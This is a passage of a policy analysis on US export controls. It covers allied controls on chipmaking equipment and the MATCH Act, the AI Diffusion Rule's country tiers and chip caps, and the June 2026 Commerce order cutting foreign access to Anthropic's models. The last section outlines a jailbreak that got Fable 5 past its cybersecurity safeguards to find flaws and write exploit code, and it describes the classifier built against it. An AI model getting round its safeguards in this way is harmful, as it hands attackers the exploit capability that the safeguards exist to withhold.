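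The result depends on the machines being interchangeable. If the smallest supplier made something that nobody else could, its refusal alone would stop the factory. ASML is in roughly that position in EUV lithography. The example also leaves out stockpiling. A buyer that expects the second and third suppliers to stop selling will order as much as it can beforehand.

### From the American rule to the allied ones

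From 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to export EUV machines to China, and the company has never shipped one there. The rule that the US Commerce Department issued on October 7, 2022 went much further. It restricted sales of high-end AI chips to China, as well as sales of almost any American item for a Chinese fab that made advanced chips. Processors counted as advanced if they were made with a manufacturing generation of 16 nanometres or below. The rule also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting such production, even if they handled no American goods.

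The United States imposed controls before its allies had agreed to follow. Allen and Goldston (2025) quote an American official who admitted that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report for the think tank CSIS. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, later said she had to make sure "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

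In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan then announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, which took effect in July. The Dutch government issued its own rule in June, which covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines from September and, like Japan's, did not name China.

Both governments worried about lost sales and Chinese retaliation. China still provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). As the Dutch moved closer to American policy, China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, warned that "China won't just swallow this". In July 2023, days after the Dutch rule appeared, Beijing announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It cited national security, but the timing suggested a warning. In Tokyo, some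 policymakers and business leaders had feared both provoking Beijing and hurting companies that relied on Chinese customers (Park, 2026, *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*).

A third fear was that Washington would apply its own law to their companies. In October 2023 it did so for two older ASML immersion models bound for advanced Chinese fabs, because the machines contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought those models under its own licensing. ASML went back to applying to The Hague for permission, though this had less effect on what it could sell than on which government decided.

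The American rule of December 2, 2024 turned this arrangement into a general offer. The Commerce Department added 140 companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. It also expanded the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers some goods made abroad with American technology, to include foreign equipment containing any amount of American-origin chips. The rule counted a chip as American if an American machine had helped to make it, which, as Allen and Goldston point out, includes effectively every chip in the world.

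But the department exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries that it trusted to run comparable controls. It gave no such exemption to equipment makers in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel and Malaysia. The Dutch and Japanese governments thus kept the right to control their own companies' exports, on the understanding that they would largely do as the United States wished.

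### What allied law allows

Allies sometimes attributed their narrower controls to their narrower laws, with some justification. Most allied systems grew out of international agreements against the spread of weapons, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Adding an item to the arrangement's list requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out controls directed against any one state.

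The comparison below follows the online version of the CSIS report and describes the position in March 2025.

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control an item without international agreement | Yes | Yes, for public security or human rights | Yes, under a 1949 trade law |
| Stop exports to a named company | Yes | Only through sanctions | Only for certain weapons or military links |
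| Control unlisted items by their intended use | Yes, including advanced chipmaking | Mainly for weapons and military uses | For weapons and military uses |
| Apply its rules to goods made abroad | Yes | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

For its 2023 rules, the Dutch government relied on Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, which lets a member state restrict unlisted goods for its own security. The EU could not have ordered the Netherlands to impose these restrictions. Most allies had no equivalent of the American rule restricting US citizens and companies from supporting Chinese chipmaking. This gap matters for repairs because a government can stop a spare part at the border more easily than a technician who already lives near the fab.

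CSIS concludes that the gap reflects allies' willingness and capacity to enforce controls as well as their lack of legal powers. If the Netherlands could require export licenses for some immersion machines on security grounds, it could probably have required them for more. As of March 2025, no ally had publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI and chip companies by name, as the United States had. No ally had banned sales of equipment for advanced chips to all of China either, though Taiwan had partly done so.

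### The dispute over servicing

American negotiators also wanted allies to stop maintaining machines that China already had. According to ChinaTalk's June 2026 analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to do this work in advanced fabs, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors are allowed to, even on machines they could no longer sell there.

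The Trump administration had not substantially tightened the equipment controls since taking office in January 2025. In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. One of its sponsors, Senator Pete Ricketts, complained that the existing arrangement "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

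The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give American officials 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese plants it covers. A machine qualifies if no "country of concern", such as China, makes enough comparable machines to meet 75 percent of those countries' demand. Every immersion DUV machine would be on the list from the start. Officials would meanwhile press allied governments to refuse licences for this equipment throughout China, and for exports to the listed plants and servicing there. The countrywide ban would exempt existing fabs in China that belong to foreign companies, such as South Korean memory makers.

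After 150 days the State and Commerce departments would have to certify either that each supplier country had adopted matching controls or that diplomacy had failed. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a government already taking verifiable steps. If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to that country's equipment and prohibit the servicing. The bill defines servicing to include remote software updates, training and maintenance advice. It asserts authority over foreign items with any American content.

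The department could lift these rules once an ally matched them, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own. The bill therefore resembles the December 2024 exemption with a deadline. It also describes a negotiated agreement as "the best and most sustainable path" and would have officials assess "positive incentives", but it provides no money for them. The House version's statement of aims omits the sentence about a negotiated agreement.

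FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the ban on servicing, thinks it could make the machines behind Huawei's chips obsolete within a few years. Some of the experts ChinaTalk cites expect the machines to stop working within one year. ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful, because ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could go to work directly for the fabs. Chinese suppliers might also replace some parts, including the lasers in DUV machines. ChinaTalk finds the bill unclear on whether specialist laser makers could keep supplying Chinese fabs. The Senate text appears to bar most such sales to the listed plants, so continued supply may depend on how strictly the Commerce Department enforces it.

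### How the Dutch responded

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to argue against the bill. It was the cabinet's second such visit in a short period, NL Times reported in *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The objections had sharpened by November, when the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China altogether (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

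ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third the year before. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. ASML sold €11.7 billion of goods and services in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, China's 20 percent share would be worth about €9.4 billion a year, so the estimate amounts to most of ASML's Chinese business. Demand from AI companies elsewhere would soften the loss, and it weakens any claim that ASML could not survive without China.

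Dutch politicians framed the dispute as one about who decides on Dutch exports. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that his country must make its own export decisions, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" while standing beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. Dutch members of parliament wrote to American lawmakers that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress.

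The European Commission backed them. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The bill could affect the Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, according to the same article.

The MATCH Act's backers had attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress tries to pass every December. The lobbying briefly seemed to be working when a Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, called the act too broad and said that it might have to wait until 2027. But the compromise text of the defence bill, which negotiators released on December 8, included the act, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*. The next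 day, a House committee was due to take up the text and Sjoerdsma was due to begin talks in Washington. If the act became law in mid-December with the Senate's timetable intact, the first deadline for allies would fall in mid-May 2027.

### How far the controls slowed China

China had not caught up in chipmaking by the time Congress took up the bill. Chung judges that it still cannot make high-quality advanced chips for frontier AI at scale, and he estimates that the United States owns roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China. It is unclear how much the equipment controls contributed to either gap, because China was behind before they began and the number of chips it owns also depends on how many it could buy abroad.

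China still made progress. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China. TSMC had begun mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so China was about five years behind, but it made the processor without an EUV machine. Chung reports that some industry experts believe Huawei's AI chips are also made with older immersion machines, which exporters could still sell to China for less advanced work. FDD Action says that Chinese companies imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used them, with multi-patterning, to make advanced processors. Both Chung and FDD Action want tighter controls, but their account is consistent with ASML's large sales to China in these years.

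Chinese AI models are a poor measure of whether controls on chip-making equipment have worked. The company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which startled investors in January 2025, on Nvidia chips that the United States did not restrict until October 2023. R1 showed what Chinese engineers could do with imported chips, but it was little evidence of whether China could make its own.

ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the standard that advanced chips require, but finds no Chinese lithography tool near that standard. China fell furthest behind where only one foreign company made the machine and that company's government allowed no sales to China. Lithography is also harder to master, so the controls do not account for all of the difference.

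ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in that argument, and Chung replies that Beijing would almost certainly pursue self-sufficiency anyway. Both may be right. Controls can deny China good machines for several years while giving Chinese toolmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from ASML. Nobody has convincingly measured which effect is larger, and the answer matters more if the next few years of AI development are decisive.

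### Threats and persuasion

Park describes the 2023 agreement with Japan as a success for persuasion. The order of events partly supports him, because Japan and the Netherlands announced their main rules before Washington claimed authority over ASML's older immersion machines. Each country also used its own law. They may have shared some of the American concern about China's armed forces, since a government that thought the controls pointless could have offered much less.

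Yet Dutch and Japanese officials knew throughout that refusal might not protect their companies' sales, because the United States had already used its Foreign Direct Product Rule against Huawei in 2020. In Putnam's terms, that threat widened the range of deals that could pass at home. Its effect was clearest in 2024, when the Dutch government took over licensing for the two models that the United States had already restricted, regaining control of the decision while giving up little trade.

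Neither negotiation nor the threat of compulsion had worked on servicing by early December 2026. ChinaTalk says that years of negotiation had achieved little, which is the best argument for compulsion. But Congress had openly threatened it for eight months without winning a Dutch concession either. The threat had led Jetten and Sjoerdsma to promise "everything in their power" to stop the bill, which would make a later compromise harder to defend at home. This fits Putnam's warning that public threats can shrink the set of acceptable deals. The Dutch cabinet was nonetheless preparing for the bill to pass, and may yet prefer its own ban on servicing to an American one.

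Park argues that Washington should acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. He also thinks the Trump administration's divisions over selling Nvidia's AI chips to China have made American policy less credible. A Dutch minister will find it hard to explain why ASML should give up customers for a policy that Washington might trade away. The MATCH Act would partly answer this objection by writing the equipment controls into law, so that a president could not drop them in a bargain with Beijing.

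ChinaTalk compares the dispute with the one over the Soviet pipeline, but expects less damage this time because the allies have had years of warning and already tolerate some American extraterritorial enforcement against the smuggling of banned tools. It also considers the bill a much smaller source of resentment than President Trump's threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO. The Netherlands joined an American-led chip pact in June, the same month that Sjoerdsma went to Washington to oppose the bill.

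The Netherlands also has less practical power to resist American pressure than France had in 1982, when a French company could replace the missing American rotors. The Dutch government could order ASML to keep serving China, but ASML would then risk losing the American parts that it needs for every customer. To avoid that risk, ASML would have to redesign its machines without those parts, beginning with the light sources from San Diego.

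## The AI Diffusion Rule and the ranking of allies

The United States had already asked allies to limit their sales of chip-making equipment to China. In January 2025 it also limited how many advanced AI chips most of its allies could buy. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups and capped chip sales to the middle group, which included Poland, Portugal, Israel and Singapore. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply, and began making separate agreements instead, starting in the Gulf.

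### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule a week before President Joe Biden left office. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's legal text, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions based on the location of the buyer and of its parent company's headquarters.

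| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt allies | 18 countries and territories | No licence for local companies that certified they would follow the rules |
| Middle group | About 120 countries, by Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* | A national cap, with several ways around it |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others, plus Macau | The strict controls already in force |

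Twelve of the exempt allies were in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The bureau gave two criteria. The government had to have measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use AI to serve interests the country shared with the United States. The second criterion is vague, and the bureau did not explain how any country met or failed to meet it.

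### How the caps worked

The bureau measured chips by their total processing performance (TPP), so that one cap could cover both a few powerful chips and many weaker ones. A chip's TPP is the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform each second, in trillions, doubled because each step counts as two operations, then multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training frontier models in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 990 trillion of these steps a second on 8-bit numbers. Its rating is therefore 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the same rating for the newer H200, and the two chips have equal processing performance, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. The rule allowed each country in the middle group a total of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027:

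790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded each country's allowance to 50,000. Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its allowance and refuse them afterwards.

Buyers in the middle group had several other routes. The table converts each limit into H100 chips at the same rating.

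| Route | Limit in millions of TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| National allowance, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
| National allowance if the government gave security assurances | 1,580 | 99,700 |
| One validated company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 99,900 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,700 |

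A validated company was one that the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved after checking its security. According to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a validated company's chips did not count against the national allowance, and several such companies could operate in the same country. The caps were therefore much looser for a country whose companies were willing to accept American conditions.

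Companies from the United States and the exempt allies could apply for a broader approval that let them build data centres almost anywhere. Approved companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the exempt countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's entire national allowance, and would then have owned much of the computing power in the country.

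### Controls on finished models

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and more easily remove its safeguards. The bureau required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Companies from the United States and the exempt allies did not need a licence if they took certain security measures, and the bureau would normally refuse licences to everyone else.

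This control was extraterritorial. A French company that trained such a model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Polish company, and would probably not have received one. The control didn't cover published weights, or unpublished models no more capable than the best published one. It also didn't restrict the use of American models over the internet. The June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models targeted that use.

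The national cap would not have stopped a middle-group country from reaching the 10^26 threshold. One developer with 49,900 H100s in a single cluster, running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, could have completed that much training in about two months. The bureau aimed to keep these countries behind the leading developers as training runs grew. It set the limits for validated companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

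### How the rule divided Europe

Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the exempt list. Thirteen of NATO's 32 members had full access, including the United States. Taiwan and neutral Ireland, which have no defence treaty with Washington, ranked above the other 19 NATO members, which the United States had promised to defend.

The rule also divided the EU's single market. A Polish company's German subsidiary could not use Germany's exemption, because its parent was in Poland. A German company that wanted to put chips in a Polish data centre needed either the bureau's validation or a licence that counted against Poland's allowance.

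The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, and its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits and was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Commission took up the complaint on behalf of all 27 members, although France, Germany and eight others had lost very little.

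Poland had particular reason to feel slighted. It spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member and hosted thousands of American troops. Its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticised the decision and said the government would try to have it changed. Switzerland, also in the middle group, raised the matter with Washington. For most of these countries, 50,000 advanced chips was probably far more than they had or were about to buy, so their immediate loss was small. They objected mainly to the public judgement about their reliability and to the risk that investors would build elsewhere.

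### Narrow or wide exports

The rule's defenders thought that the United States should use its lead in chips while it had one. Companies would have to meet American standards for cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains to get more chips than their country's share. To secure a larger allowance, a government would have to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. There was some precedent for such conditions in 2024, when the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of a deal with Microsoft that the American government had encouraged.

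Defenders also wanted to keep frontier training in countries they trusted. The bureau cited evidence that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. It argued that a gradual spread would give governments time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters were available everywhere. The developer Anthropic supported the rule and wanted a lower limit on small orders, because a smuggler could set up many buyers to place them.

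Nvidia and other American technology companies opposed the Diffusion Rule. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that customers in the middle group would turn to China if they could not count on American supplies. David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI, similarly argued for wide exports. He thought the United States would win the competition with China by getting as much of the world as possible to build on American technology.

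Washington's leverage from the caps depended on what buyers could get elsewhere. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip in late 2025, had a TPP of 12,032, about three-quarters of an H100's. But China could not make such chips in large numbers, so few countries could have replaced American supplies quickly. The critics' argument was stronger over the longer term, because a government that had seen where the United States ranked it would have more reason to pay for an alternative. Two of the critics, Nvidia and Microsoft, stood to lose sales, which is a reason to discount their predictions, though they could still be right.

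### The withdrawal and the Gulf agreements

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The last reason repeated a complaint the allies had made. It is less clear whether that complaint decided the matter, because American companies had also lobbied against the rule and the new president had little attachment to his predecessor's policy.

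The department kept control over foreign buyers. When it rescinded the rule, it also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The department promised a replacement rule but gave no date.

Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of its newer Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, as a first instalment. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, four-fifths of them for American companies. The Emirates promised to help pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as its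 own, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones.

Deliveries to the Gulf states' own companies took longer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, with security and reporting conditions. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the rating of an H100, so G42's approval alone exceeded what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the Emirates as a country for three years. But it was close to what the rule would have allowed G42 by the end of 2025 if the bureau had validated the company. The larger difference was in how a country qualified. Under the rule, companies would have applied against published security standards, whereas the Gulf governments negotiated directly with the president, and their agreements included investment in the United States.

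### The export programme and the rule of November 2026

In July 2025 Trump formalised the policy of wide exports as the American AI Exports Program. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* aimed to get other countries to adopt American AI technology, standards and governance models, partly to strengthen relations with allies. Groups of companies would offer complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government would support the proposals it selected with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The Commerce Department invited public comments on the programme that October through the Federal Register (2025). CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* describes the department's plan to promote a "menu of priority AI export packages" to allies and partners.

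For eighteen months the old rule was neither enforced nor formally repealed, so companies were unsure which parts still applied. On May 31, 2026, the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips. Before then, a gap in enforcement may have let some of these subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips without a licence, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Administration officials disputed that any gap had existed.

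The replacement took effect on November 19, 2026. It repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It mainly targeted Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. A data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides customers from China or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12,000,000 TPP (roughly 760 H100s). Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days to get a licence.

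The new rule also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those sold to American companies there. The administration cited the risk of diversion. It released the rule just as Trump set off for Asia to meet President Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

Singapore responded cautiously. Its ministries said they were studying the measure (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Both statements came in the first two days, and Singapore could still press for changes while the bureau took public comments until January.

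### What open ranking gains and costs

A published ranking has advantages for the country that makes it. Companies can plan because they know the limits years ahead. Every government can see what it must do to get more, and a rich one cannot simply buy a better place. The Diffusion Rule let countries double their allowance by tightening their controls, and some might well have done so if the bureau had enforced the rule for a few years.

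But a public ranking is hard for a lower-ranked government to accept at home. A Polish minister could have promised Washington stricter checks on chip sales in a private negotiation and presented the result as a success. Once a published list had placed Poland in a lower tier, the same promise would have looked like an admission that it belonged there. In Putnam's terms, the list shrank the set of deals that could win approval in Warsaw. It also gave 17 EU members the same grievance at once, which made it easy for the Commission to speak for them.

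Washington also lost some leverage over the 18 exempt allies, as Snyder's account of firm commitments would predict, because the ranking gave them a fairly firm promise of access without requiring anything new in return. The later bilateral deals kept that leverage, but other governments cannot tell what standard they have to meet and may conclude that investment counts for more than security or loyalty.

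The rule is weak evidence that unilateral action damages alliances, because Washington withdrew it before any ally had to decide whether to comply, retaliate or buy elsewhere. The new licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil may provide a better test. Like the Diffusion Rule, they give American cloud companies easier access to chips than local companies, so governments there may find it simplest to host American data centres. That would bring them more computing power but leave them more exposed to the "kill switch" that Scott and Pan found allies already fear.

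## The June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using its two newest models. The order made no exception for allies. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for all customers. The department lifted the order on June 30 but kept the right to bring it back. Earlier that year, Scott and Pan had reported that allies feared an American "kill switch", and the order was the first clear case of one being used on a frontier model.

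### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In early April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than most human experts. Because attackers could use the same skill, the company withheld the model from public sale and gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers discover them. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

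Kerry (2026) writes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that the first participants were all American and that foreign diplomats were frustrated. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. The European Commission also had some legal leverage. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure to get access, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August.

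Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on May 29 and then offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. On June 2 the company announced that Glasswing would add about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the new organisations included NATO and Samsung. ENISA could not use the model yet. The agency was still discussing with Anthropic how to keep access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

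Also on June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily show the American government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Trump's adviser David Sacks had made sure that the order avoided a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. On June 12, the government imposed a licensing regime on Anthropic alone.

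### From release to recall

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that American officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

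Amazon researchers had meanwhile found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic announced that night that it was cutting off all customers.

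| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved American companies and agencies |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily over the next few days. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

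On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

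### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He gave no evidence, but Anthropic's own statements lend the fear some support. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so anyone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. On June 2, one week before it released Fable 5, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities.

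An administration official told Axios that the government issued the order only after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This suggests that officials also wanted to give American defenders time to fix their systems before foreign attackers could use the model. A ban on foreign access serves that purpose better than it addresses the jailbreak, which American criminals could use as easily as Russian ones.

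### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, said that officials had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same task and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do that too. If these results are right, foreign users could already get from a Chinese model whatever the Amazon technique gave them.

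Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company said that no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law setting out a fair and transparent procedure based on technical facts.

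Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted its product back on sale, but its account is far more detailed than anything the government published during the dispute. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the tests show only that this jailbreak was minor. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and a government might reasonably not want to wait until that happens.

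Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to issue the order. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

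On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer sued, but the suit was still at an early stage when the Commerce Department lifted the order. Farrell and Newman had found in 2019 that the American government lacked a good legal way to make internet companies cut off foreigners. Lutnick claimed to have one for AI models, but the dispute ended without settling whether he did.

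### Why nationality was hard to check

A company that sells an online service usually knows how its customers pay and roughly where they are, but this information doesn't show their citizenship. The order covered foreigners living in the United States but not Americans travelling overseas. If Anthropic had blocked every connection from abroad, it would still have served those foreigners and would have cut off those Americans.

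Nationality is even harder to check for business customers. Suppose an American bank buys accounts for 10,000 employees. Its New York office includes British and Indian citizens, and its London office includes Americans. The bank may know each employee's nationality, but Anthropic does not. If the bank builds Fable 5 into a service for its own clients, even the bank may not know a user's nationality. Checking passports would not settle every case either, because American export rules ordinarily treat permanent residents like citizens.

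US export law has long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". A laboratory can apply that rule to a few dozen employees whose nationalities it has on file, but Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and the order took effect immediately. The order also covered the company's own foreign staff.

In his second letter, Lutnick avoided the difficulty by approving organisations instead of individuals. An approved company's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 alongside their American colleagues. A British engineer at an approved American bank therefore got access, but one protecting a hospital in Leeds did not.

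### What allied defenders and testers lost

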